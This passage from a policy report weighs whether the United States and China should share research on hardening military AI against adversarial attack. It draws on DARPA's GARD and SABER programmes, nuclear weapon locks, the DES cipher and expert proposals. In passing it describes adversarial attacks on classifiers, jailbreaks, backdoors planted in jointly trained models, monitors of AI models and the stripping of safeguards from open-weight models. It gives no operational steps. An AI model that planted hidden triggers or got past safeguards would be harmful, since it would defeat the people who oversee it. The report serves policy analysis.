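| Main product | General defences and ways to test them | A team and toolkit for attacking AI in military vehicles and drones |
| New attacks | Out of scope | Wanted |
| Foreign participants | Allowed, subject to security and export laws | Excluded, though permanent US residents may do some unclassified work |
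| Publication | No restrictions expected on fundamental research | Only with DARPA's permission |
| Handling of information | No special safeguards for fundamental research | Some work at SECRET level, and a SECRET clearance needed for the exercises |

DARPA's calls for GARD in 2019 and SABER in 2025 apply the same secrecy test, which has no special rule for robustness research. DARPA restricts publication if the research is likely to disclose "performance characteristics of military systems", or manufacturing technologies, that are unique and critical to defence. It expected that GARD's researchers could avoid such disclosures, but that SABER's might not.

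SABER's scoring system illustrates which facts stay hidden. DARPA gives the attacking team a score of

1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

where P is the fraction of the target's normal performance that survives the attack, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The θs are weights that reflect how much each of these matters in the exercise. DARPA wants the score to rise 40 percent above its starting level over the nine months of each series.

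Suppose each weight is one third and T and C both stay at 0.5. If an improved attack cuts the surviving performance from 80 to 40 percent, the score rises from about 1.67 to 2.14, a gain of 29 percent. The team could also raise its score by making the attack faster or cheaper, without doing more damage. Even if China learned that the team had met the 40 percent target, which is in a public document, it would not know how brittle the drones were. It would need P itself, which DARPA would have reason to withhold.

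SABER is much less open than GARD, but it is difficult to say why because the programmes differ in several ways. GARD studied general methods and built defences, while SABER studies military systems and builds attacks. One bidder was told that SABER "is not interested in defense". The SABER call also came six years after GARD's, and relations with China worsened in between.

The passage of time can't be the whole explanation, because IARPA published its final report on TrojAI, including all the unsolved problems, ten months after DARPA issued the SABER call. It is harder to tell whether DARPA is mainly protecting its new attacks or facts about its weapons, because no programme in this small group separates the two. An openly published defence for a particular American drone, or a classified programme on general defences, would help settle the question.

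Contacts between agencies were closed to the public even while general research was open. The Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Kickoff Workshop* (2020), led by Jill Crisman, the Pentagon's technical director for AI, brought together defence and intelligence staff. The group advertised the two-day meeting on a public website but sent the connection details only to government employees and contractors. This is weak evidence of secrecy about robustness in particular, since governments routinely close internal meetings to the public.

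A larger difficulty is that a secret programme may leave no public trace. If an American laboratory had found a far better way to harden classifiers and kept it secret, GARD's public record would look the same. DARPA's answers to SABER's bidders hint that work classified above SECRET exists. The agency ruled out techniques above that level but advised bidders to mention any experience with them. The public record can therefore show that the United States shares much of what it knows about robustness, but not that it shares the best of that knowledge.

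### What China publishes

Some Chinese work on deceiving AI is also public, such as Tencent's demonstration on a Tesla. But Tencent is a company, so its openness does not indicate what the PLA would release.

Open work of this kind does not show what the PLA has learned about its own drones, or whether it has a pattern that defeats American ones. A Chinese laboratory could publish an attack on a civilian product and keep its tests on a captured missile seeker secret, just as DARPA published GARD's tools and restricts SABER's results. China may separate open from restricted work in the same way, but evidence for that would have to come from the terms of Chinese military research contracts.

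A published attack is also ambiguous evidence of intent. Publication lets the other side train against the attack, so an army that planned to rely on that exact pattern in a war would probably not release it. It might still release a pattern it considered too ordinary to keep secret.

### Papers with authors from both countries

Many American and Chinese researchers write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers in the two countries collaborate on AI more than those in any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has kept that position since. But American researchers write a large majority of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors.

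Bucknall and colleagues excluded 2023 and 2024 because the records were incomplete, so their data end before the most recent tightening of relations and can't show whether joint work has since declined. Because a paper with authors from the United States, China and Britain counts once for China and once for Britain, the national shares can't be added together. The figures also cover AI safety as a whole, so joint work on robustness could have grown or shrunk without much effect on the total.

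Some of the two countries' shared history in AI is commercial. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, which were widely adopted. ResNet-50, the classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked in their transfer experiments, is one of these networks. Building on the same design is one way the two countries could come to have common flaws.

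Co-authorship is better evidence about scientists than about governments. A researcher in Boston may work with one in Beijing who knows a useful technique, without either defence ministry approving or even noticing. Bucknall and colleagues find that the two countries' governments have cooperated on AI much less than their universities or companies have. Joint papers show that, at least until the early 2020s, military rivalry had not stopped individual scientists from working together on AI safety, but not that either government would agree to an official exchange.

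### The rules on sharing

The US Defense Department follows National Security Decision Directive 189 in distinguishing open from closed science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike work whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or national security reasons. The department's policy is to leave the publication of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and the GARD call repeats both the definition and the policy.

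A GARD contractor whose work was classed as fundamental research did not have to apply the department's safeguards for sensitive defence information, but would have had to start if the nature of the work changed. Within one project, a company may do restricted work while its university subcontractor does fundamental research and publishes freely. DARPA did not allow this under SABER. When a bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without limits on publication, DARPA replied that it would have to review and approve any publication.

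Bucknall and colleagues describe national guidance recommending that academics check collaborators against sanctions lists, look for military links and consider how others could misuse the results. American researchers may also need to consult the Commerce Control List, which names items subject to export controls, such as encryption software. Few of these checks cover the details of a particular technology, so they do little to help a researcher decide whether a paper on hardening classifiers is riskier than one on making a chatbot more accurate.

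Under these rules, an American professor could probably publish a paper on resisting deceptive images with a colleague at a civilian Chinese university, but could not tell that colleague what a SABER exercise had revealed about a particular drone. Working with a partner at a military-linked Chinese university would probably cause difficulties even if the paper contained nothing sensitive.

The exemption for fundamental research covers results that scientists intend to share with everyone, so it offers little protection to American and Chinese laboratories that privately exchange unpublished methods. An American researcher can therefore publish a hardening method openly, making it available to China too, more easily than trade it to a Chinese laboratory.

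## Historical cases of sharing and withholding protective technology

Long before military AI existed, American officials had to choose between publishing protective technology and giving it directly to a rival. In the 1960s they publicly described locks for nuclear weapons, and in the 1980s they refused to help China build them. The decisions on record cover very different technologies, but each raises the question of whether the knowledge that made the rival safer would also have helped it fight.

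### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating without the right code. According to Bellovin (2004), PALs are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies, who were the original reason for the locks.

Around 1960, American inspectors found German and Turkish aircraft on runways with American nuclear bombs aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At the German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said that if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the inspection, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

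In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the options he received in May and a crash programme that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up.

The first permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, had three-digit combinations. Later ones took codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If a six-digit lock allows ten guesses, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of opening it. A skilled thief would rather bypass the lock, which was fairly easy to do on early models by rewiring the weapon. Designers therefore buried later locks deep inside the weapon and added a protective skin, so that anyone who breaks in ruins the weapon. The exact workings of modern PALs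 are secret.

Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices that prevent detonation in accidents such as an aircraft crash and fire. One kind isolates the detonators until it receives a pattern of signals that stray current is very unlikely to produce. Designers can calculate how well such barriers work. If each of two independent barriers fails in one in a thousand accidents, both fail in one in a million. This calculation does not apply to a thief, who would supply the right signal on purpose.

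The United States usually leaves the signal pattern that prevents accidents unclassified but keeps the design of the lock secret. This resembles the distinction between reliability and robustness, and it supports the idea that states guard knowledge about robustness more closely. However, American officials were quite willing to tell Moscow that such locks existed.

### What Moscow learned

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave a public speech describing permissive action links (PALs), locks designed to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because he wanted the Soviet Union to adopt the idea. He explained what PALs were for, but not how to build one that a skilled thief couldn't bypass. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared the technology to reduce the risk of accidental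 or rogue launches, and earlier contacts between the two sides were important to the effort's success.

It is hard to tell how much American encouragement influenced the Soviet decision to build locks for nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Fidel Castro had urged Soviet leaders to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. The crisis strengthened their determination to keep nuclear weapons under central control, and they might have built locks anyway.

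The locks may have helped Soviet forces fight, but probably not by much. American commanders resisted PALs until they saw that locked weapons gave them more freedom. In a crisis they could scatter the weapons, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, and still keep control. Soviet commanders could gain the same freedom. But a locked weapon is useless if the code can't reach it. The US Navy left its weapons at sea without PALs partly because communicating with submarines is difficult.

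In the algebraic model, a technique's turning point is 1,000 times its effect in war, g, divided by its effect on accidents, c. A permissive action link (PAL) might score 0.1 on g and 0.5 on c, which gives a turning point of 200. Washington would then want Moscow to have the lock if an accident were more than twice as bad for the United States as victory is good. These scores are invented too, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would make a PAL more useful in war than in preventing accidents.

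A government that shares its locks for nuclear weapons also can't be sure that the recipient will use them properly. Even the American military reportedly set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros.

### China's request

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States helped some rivals with nuclear safety and security but not others. He finds that this depended partly on how complex the technology was and whether the experts on each side already knew each other. An official can explain a simple lock on a nuclear weapon in a speech, but engineers pass on the practical know-how behind a sophisticated one by working together, which may reveal how the weapon itself is built. Working together is easier for engineers who already trust each other. RAND similarly holds that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with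 China and Pakistan, although circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing.

Hecker (2026), a participant, gives a different reason in China's case. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* draws on his years as director of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1982 Agnew, also a former director of Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs), and he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

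The legal objection is questionable. The treaty forbids transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but it forbids helping a state make them only if it does not count that state as a nuclear power. China tested its first bomb in 1964, early enough to count as one, and a lock would not have given it a new weapon. The officials were at least reading the treaty cautiously, and they may have had other worries.

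By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that China might already have received help with PALs from Russia. If they were right, the refusal only delayed China's locks. They also concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. A Chinese warhead apparently lacked one-point safety, so an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive at a single point might have caused a nuclear explosion.

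Hecker's history makes it harder to blame limited cooperation on a shortage of contacts. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting since the late 1970s. Five Americans toured Lop Nur in 1990, and in October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main weapons laboratory in Mianyang. He then recommended cooperation on weapons safety, among other subjects, because his hosts were particularly interested in it. The State Department limited the first exchanges to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and a six-agency group supervised them. Hecker recalls that most of Washington was worried about espionage and possible Chinese links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes.

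The experts knew each other, but that wasn't enough. Hecker's experience still fits part of Ding's explanation, since he expected the two sides to need some years of shared science before they trusted each other enough to discuss weapons safety. He also has a stake in this account, because he championed the exchanges that the government restricted.

The United States and China began joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing a system for protecting nuclear materials. A House committee led by Christopher Cox then concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. According to Hecker, the exchanges collapsed after the committee's report in 1999. The alleged theft was unrelated to the joint work on guarding materials.

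Official cooperation later revived, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but cooperation has since lapsed again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) blames strategic competition and now helps run unofficial meetings of experts, most recently at the centre in July 2026. Keeping nuclear material away from thieves is about as pure a shared good as the two countries have. The lapse suggests that bad relations, and not only a technology's competitive value, can stop governments from cooperating on it.

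Helping with the warheads themselves would have been a harder choice than helping with locks. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's group that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. Hecker, citing a history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, writes that the tests of 1992 to 1996 were also important in modernising the arsenal. One test, conducted while his group was in Mianyang, demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads that would later enable China to put several on one missile. Another, in July 1996, demonstrated an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. The same programme thus made China's warheads both safer and more capable, and American advice on safety might well have helped with capability too.

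### Pakistan and the fear of higher readiness

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and its political instability gave the United States an obvious interest in their security. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to help guard the weapons, but it did not share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorised use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle than it had been with China, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

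According to RAND, American policymakers also objected because they feared that firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher level of readiness, raising the total risk. This is the risk compensation that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe describe. If a lock halved the yearly chance that somebody would misuse a given ready weapon, but Pakistan kept three times as many weapons ready, the risk would rise by half.

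The fear that PALs would lead Pakistani generals to scatter their weapons had some basis, since American commanders had accepted the locks partly for the freedom to do the same. But the United States withheld the locks, so nobody found out whether they would have had that effect. The Pakistani generals also had reason to be cautious, because a lock designed in America might contain a hidden means of disabling the weapon.

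### A hardened cipher and a secret attack

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, once helped strengthen a cipher that anyone could use, but kept secret the attack it was strengthened against. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, the predecessor of NIST, wanted a standard cipher for protecting computer data and asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the bureau's first call for designs in May 1973 drew few responses, and it issued another in August 1974. IBM supplied the winning design.

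NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* records two public workshops on the cipher in 1976 and its adoption as a federal standard in 1977. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, published the cipher in full, so a Soviet ministry could use it as freely as an American bank could.

On the NSA's advice, IBM had shortened the key, the secret number used to scramble and unscramble a message, to 56 bits. It had also changed the S-boxes, the tables the cipher uses to substitute one group of bits for another. Critics suspected that the agency had planted a secret way in.

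In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses how the two messages in each of many pairs will differ, then obtains their encrypted versions. If the cipher is weak, some differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use these to gradually work out the key. The Data Encryption Standard resisted this attack much better than it would have if its S-boxes, the substitution tables it uses to scramble data, had been chosen at random.

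IBM had designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to resist differential cryptanalysis. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir report that Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, told them his team had known of the attack in 1974. Coppersmith later described some of the safeguards in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. They forced an attacker to obtain the encrypted versions of messages the attacker had chosen, totaling more than 10¹⁵ bytes (about a million gigabytes). The NSA had asked IBM to keep the attack secret because it was powerful against many other ciphers.

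For some 13 years, anyone could use the defence without knowing what it defended against. A rival government that adopted the cipher would have gained protection from an American technique, but the NSA kept the technique for use against every cipher without such safeguards. The short key also limited what a rival gained. Each bit that IBM removed halved the number of possible keys, leaving about 72 quadrillion at 56 bits and bringing a search of all of them closer to what a rich intelligence agency could afford. Whether the NSA wanted a short key for that reason remains disputed.

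A state that tried to do the same with AI, releasing a hardened model while concealing the attack it had trained the model to resist, would have a harder time than the NSA did. In experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Awad and colleagues, hardened classifiers were good stand-ins for developing attacks on other models, so releasing one would help attackers. Suspicion would also be harder to dispel. Doubts about the S-boxes lasted until other cryptographers discovered the attack themselves, even though the S-boxes are short tables that anyone can study line by line. Nobody can yet inspect a large model that way and be sure it contains no hidden trigger.

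### When the protection is from you

Submarine quieting is a closer parallel to drone robustness, because a navy that helped a rival quieten its submarines would find them harder to detect. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making ship propellers, breaking export rules that the United States and its allies had agreed for communist countries. A more precisely cut propeller makes less noise, so American sonar operators would have more trouble hearing a submarine that used one. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress imposed sanctions on the companies. It is uncertain how much damage the sale did, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

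Nobody in Washington proposed sharing quiet propeller technology with Moscow for the sake of safety, although there was a partial case for it. A quiet missile submarine can survive a first strike, and a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to launch early. But the same technology also quiets attack submarines, which threaten American ships, and Washington could not have limited its use to missile submarines. It would have the same difficulty with a method for hardening classifiers, which could protect a nuclear warning system and a targeting system equally well.

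The United States has also withheld knowledge that concerned only reliability. In the 1990s, the American companies Loral and Hughes had civilian satellites launched on Chinese rockets and helped their Chinese partners understand accidental launch failures. According to Hecker, investigators later claimed that China had gained "significant benefit" in making its launch vehicles more reliable and, by extension, in guiding its ballistic missiles. Loral settled with the government for $14 million in 2002, and Hughes paid $32 million.

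This case shows that even sharing ways to prevent accidents can be contentious. A more reliable civilian rocket endangers fewer people on the ground, but American officials punished the companies because greater reliability also makes a missile a better weapon.

### How well the cases fit AI

Permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, are the most encouraging precedent but the poorest match for robustness on the battlefield. The Soviet locks protected weapons from mutinous officers, thieves and allies, all of whom the United States also feared. Bellovin lists enemy countries among the threats too, but the United States did not expect to win a war by capturing and detonating Soviet bombs, so it gave up almost nothing it meant to use when it told Moscow about locks. It may well rely on deceiving Chinese drones, and helping China with a targeting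 classifier could make a planned attack unusable.

Some military AI needs something like a lock against unauthorised use. A device that stopped a drone from firing until it received an authenticated order would guard against a rogue officer or a group that had stolen the drone. If China had this device, the United States would lose little except a chance to hijack Chinese drones. Defences against a third party who feeds false launch data to a nuclear warning system are an intermediate case, because they might also make a real American attack harder to hide from China.

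Ding's point about complexity partly applies to adversarial robustness. General methods for hardening classifiers are already in published papers, much as the idea of a nuclear lock was in McNaughton's speech. But making them work in a particular weapon takes practical knowledge of its sensors, training data and failures. American and Chinese engineers could share that knowledge only by working closely together, which the rules of DARPA's SABER programme would not allow.

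These cases are a weak basis for general rules. PALs are famous largely because the United States was willing to talk about them, and writers looking for a hopeful precedent choose them. When no official thought of offering a protective technology, there is no decision to study. Cases of successful sharing may also be missing if both governments kept them secret. The surviving accounts are mostly American, and some come from people who wanted the exchanges to continue.

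There are also more possible causes than cases. Between the Soviet Union in 1962, China in 1982 and Pakistan after 2001, the locks became more complex, and the legal position, personal contacts, state of relations and fear of what the recipient would do all changed. Three decisions cannot show which of these mattered most. A better test would collect every request or proposal to share protective technology over several decades and compare those that succeeded with those that failed. The refusals would be the hardest to find. China's request for locks is on record because Agnew, who carried it to Washington, later talked about it.

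## What experts say rivals could safely share

*AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a 2019 policy brief by Imbrie and Kania for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the United States, China and Russia could reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation by working together on AI safety and security. It also raised the problem that experts have been trying to solve, which is that the same work might make machine learning more reliable and so help America's competitors field military AI faster and more effectively.

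That risk comes from help with reliability as much as from help with robustness. A drone that works in fog may reach the front sooner, whether or not anyone has hardened it against vehicles painted to fool it. The size of the risk depends partly on whether unreliable AI actually holds a military back, which Imbrie and Kania left for others to answer. If Chinese commanders would field a targeting model whatever its faults, American help with testing would not speed them up much, though it could still give them a better weapon.

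The two analysts nonetheless favoured limited engagement. A companion article from CSET first proposes steps that reveal little, such as agreeing on definitions and reviewing published research together. Researchers could then cooperate on a few subjects, including standards for checking that self-driving vehicles work as intended. Talks about testing might eventually extend to the armed forces. The article also suggests that experts from the three countries explore failsafe mechanisms and programs that supervise other programs, citing permissive action links as a precedent, but warns that such an exchange could be one-sided.

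The article proposes "robustness to shifts in context" as one subject for unofficial talks. This is closer to what this report calls reliability, because context can shift without an enemy causing it. The article's examples do not include resistance to attack.

Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, summarizes a proposal for countries to agree on how to test military AI systems, for instance on whether they can tell military targets from civilian ones. Countries would also try to understand how heavily each weighs false alarms against missed targets. This could prevent dangerous misunderstandings, but the details for a particular weapon would be useful to an enemy. For example, if a Chinese drone reported a warship only when it was at least 95 percent confident, an American crew that knew this would need to lower the drone's confidence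 only to 94 percent, which is easier than making it label the warship a fishing boat.

### Four risks and four areas of research

In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues tried more systematically to decide what rivals could work on together. The 22 researchers, none of whom listed a Chinese institution, used basic ideas from game theory to identify four risks of cooperating on AI safety. They then assessed how far each risk applied to four research areas where cooperation had begun or had prominent advocates. The results are the researchers' reasoned judgements. They did not poll other experts or weigh the risks against the benefits.

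One risk is that joint safety research will make the world's most advanced AI more capable, including in harmful ways. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score better. The technique can make a model more useful as well as safer. A state that wanted to keep such gains to itself might refuse to cooperate even if its rival gained no more than it did.

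Cooperation may also benefit a rival more than the state that offers it, which is the leader's fear in the algebraic model. It may expose secrets about other technology, since researchers estimating the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks may need to know how a country's networks operate. Finally, a partner could use its access for sabotage, for example by planting a backdoor in something the two sides built together.

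The four areas differ in how much access and new knowledge they require:

- **Verification mechanisms** check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The checker usually confirms something the other side has already declared, so it learns little that would improve its own AI. But inspectors at a data centre might notice how its owner protects it, and a partner could build in a flaw that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools openly and paying outsiders to find such flaws.
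- **Protocols** are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an AI incident. They mostly set down what everyone already knows, and the parties can leave out sensitive subjects. States do sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.
- **Infrastructure** means shared computers and software. A computing centre that two countries built for safety research could also train dangerous models. Software that merely runs tests is less sensitive, and Britain and Singapore have each produced a tool of this kind.
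- **Evaluations** measure what a model can do and how safe it is. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same methods to improve it. Instructing a language model to "think step by step", for instance, raised its scores on many tasks. A joint test may also require access to the model itself.

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They did not rank the areas within each pair or advise states to avoid the harder two.

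Robustness is not one of the four areas, but the paper touches on it when discussing programs that monitor AI models. These monitors are useful partly because models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on testing the monitors without the same risks as testing the models directly.

### Applying the four risks to robustness

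Robustness research that the United States might share with China is too varied for a single verdict, so the table rates four kinds of work on each of the four risks. The ratings are this report's rough judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues have not endorsed them.

| Kind of work | Makes advanced AI more capable | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | Low | Low, barring a breakthrough | Low | Low |
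| Defences for civilian models | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low for written methods, high for a shared model |
| Test methods | Low | Medium | Low for scoring rules, high for new attacks | Medium |
| Military systems in service | Low | High | High | High |

General theory covers questions such as why small changes to an input mislead a classifier, or why an attack on one model works on another. Sharing the answers would reveal nothing about a particular weapon. Mathematicians in each country can also check the other's proofs line by line, which leaves little room for sabotage. However, if someone found a way to make classifiers both fully robust and accurate, each military would have a strong reason to want it first. Without such a breakthrough, an official exchange of theory would add little to what researchers already publish.

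Defences for civilian models carry more risk because they make AI easier to deploy. If American engineers showed how to protect a language model from instructions planted in documents, a Chinese bank could use the method, and so could the PLA in its command systems. How the two sides cooperate matters as much as what they share. They can exchange a written method and each train their own model and keep it private, but if they train a model together, either side could plant a hidden trigger, and IARPA's TrojAI programme found no way to be sure of removing one.

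A robustness test consists of a scoring rule and a set of attacks. Suppose the two countries agree that a classifier passes if it correctly labels at least 950 of 1,000 altered pictures. A pass shows that no more than 50 of the pictures fooled it. A list of the pictures that fooled it would be far more useful to an enemy, who could try the same alterations on the real system. New attacks are sensitive for the same reason.

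Either side could also cheat in joint tests by withholding its best attack, and its rival might then trust a system that had never faced the attack most likely to defeat it. The safest things to share are therefore scoring rules and attacks that researchers have already published. These would help each side improve its own weapons without showing it where the other's were weak.

Military systems in service are the worst candidates for joint work. American engineers would need inside knowledge of a Chinese drone to harden it, and they could also use that knowledge to defeat it, so China would have as much reason to refuse the help as the United States would to withhold it.

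Nuclear warning systems are a difficult exception. The United States has good reason to want China's system to resist false alarms, but letting American engineers near it would be risky for China. Under Bucknall and colleagues' definition, states can cooperate by pursuing a common goal separately, so each government could promise to test its own warning system against false data without sharing its methods. This would only partly solve the problem, because neither could easily check that the other had kept its promise. Verification research might eventually help, if it let a state prove that its system had passed an agreed test without revealing how the system worked.

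### Exchanging procedures or technology

RAND's 2025 commentary favours keeping technical work out of the exchange where possible. It argues that China would be more likely to use AI in military and other critical settings if the AI were more robust, trustworthy and controllable. This could make China a more formidable competitor. It could also lead China to field slightly safer but still unreliable systems, one of which might start a crisis.

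RAND adds that technical safety work often has other uses. A test that measures how well a model can help hackers could also help someone train it for hacking. Research on how models work internally is meant to make them easier to check, but in a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are especially useful to developers with fewer advanced chips, including Chinese companies subject to export controls.

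RAND prefers subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and the warning signs that should prompt greater concern about a model. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed similar subjects for unofficial dialogues in 2024, including best practices and lessons from regulation. RAND concedes that even talks about procedures could encourage China to use AI more boldly, but they would at least avoid revealing the most sensitive technical details.

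Daniel Castro went further, arguing in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that the two countries could cooperate on technical safety without having similar laws. According to a summary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, he proposed joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. His examples of shared dangers were automated cyberattacks and AI that helps someone design a biological threat.

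Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, also support cooperation, but they reject a simple rule that countries should compete on capability and share everything about safety, because the two are "deeply intertwined" in practice. One of their suggestions is that the United States could pay to fix flaws in open-source software on a large scale. This would protect Chinese users along with everyone else, and it wouldn't require Beijing's agreement. The same approach would suit common flaws in public base models.

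The main reply to RAND is that withholding knowledge only delays China. Brundage and Werner argue that export controls on chips have slowed Chinese AI but can't stop China from eventually building very powerful systems. RAND had already acknowledged that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same methods, but said that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up.

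That delay of months is most valuable at the start of a war. In peacetime it brings no battlefield gain and may leave in place a fault that causes an accident. Neither country has a lead to protect in hardening methods that researchers have already published.

RAND's preference also rests on its January 2025 judgement that the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety. If a Chinese laboratory found a much better defence first, a rule against technical exchange would disadvantage the United States.

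The two camps disagree less than they appear to. RAND and Castro both want the countries to discuss incident reporting, and none of the dangers in the summary of Castro's article involves a battlefield system. Jointly testing whether chatbots refuse to help design a pathogen would reveal little about either side's weapons, but jointly testing targeting software would raise all of RAND's concerns. The case for testing chatbots doesn't address those concerns.

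### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese and American experts have jointly endorsed a list of research priorities that includes robustness. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee that included Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. The document aims to set out points of broad agreement, but it doesn't describe a vote, so readers can't tell from it how strongly participants supported a particular item.

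The consensus defines a robust system as one that behaves as intended in a wide range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. This definition combines what this report calls reliability and robustness. Two experts could therefore agree that robustness is a priority when one means coping with fog and the other means coping with enemy camouflage.

The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors would benefit from sharing research or information. Its main examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It does not apply this label to its passages on making AI robust and on testing it against attack. This is only weak evidence that participants opposed sharing such work, because the document says it does not mark every area of mutual interest.

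The list does not independently support the conclusions of Bucknall and colleagues, because it cites their paper and several people, including Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, helped to write both documents. The two documents also differ on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues placed among the harder areas. The consensus acknowledges some of that difficulty, noting that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

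The consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which share information about aviation safety, to explain why competitors might cooperate. The comparison suits accidents and criminal misuse, but it suits military robustness poorly because Boeing and Airbus do not plan to attack each other's aircraft, whereas each military may plan to defeat the other's drones.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a second meeting in May 2026, says research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". It also reports that advanced models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

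The new edition calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international problem, since nobody can recall a model's weights after release and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. One of its research priorities is to remove dangerous knowledge from these models in ways that others cannot easily reverse. This is a kind of robustness, because the method has to withstand deliberate attempts to undo it. It comes close to being a shared good, because the likely attackers are criminals and terrorists, whom Washington and Beijing both fear.

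Both editions focus on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and a drone's image classifier would probably fall outside its scope for the same reason. Its broad claim that sharing research often does little or no competitive harm therefore probably doesn't cover targeting software.

### Chinese views and the lack of a survey

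The Singapore meetings are some of the best available evidence of what Chinese experts think. The 2026 steering committee included scientists from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and the contributors included people from Alibaba and Huawei. Their participation suggests that prominent Chinese researchers want to make AI less vulnerable to attack and see value in sharing some safety research. It is weak evidence of what a PLA engineer would share, and the contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals.

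RAND reports that senior staff at some Chinese institutions have supported international cooperation on AI risks. But the two countries may mean different things by "safety". CSET's article describes a Chinese approach that covers technical reliability, "controllability" and AI's effect on social stability. American and Chinese delegates could therefore agree that AI should be controllable and still disagree about who should control it and for what purpose.

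Siddiqui and Richardson (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, examined more than 40 policy and corporate documents from both countries in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the reliability of AI systems. This suggests that officials would have something to talk about, but a shared concern doesn't imply a willingness to share solutions, because each military may want to fix the problem first.

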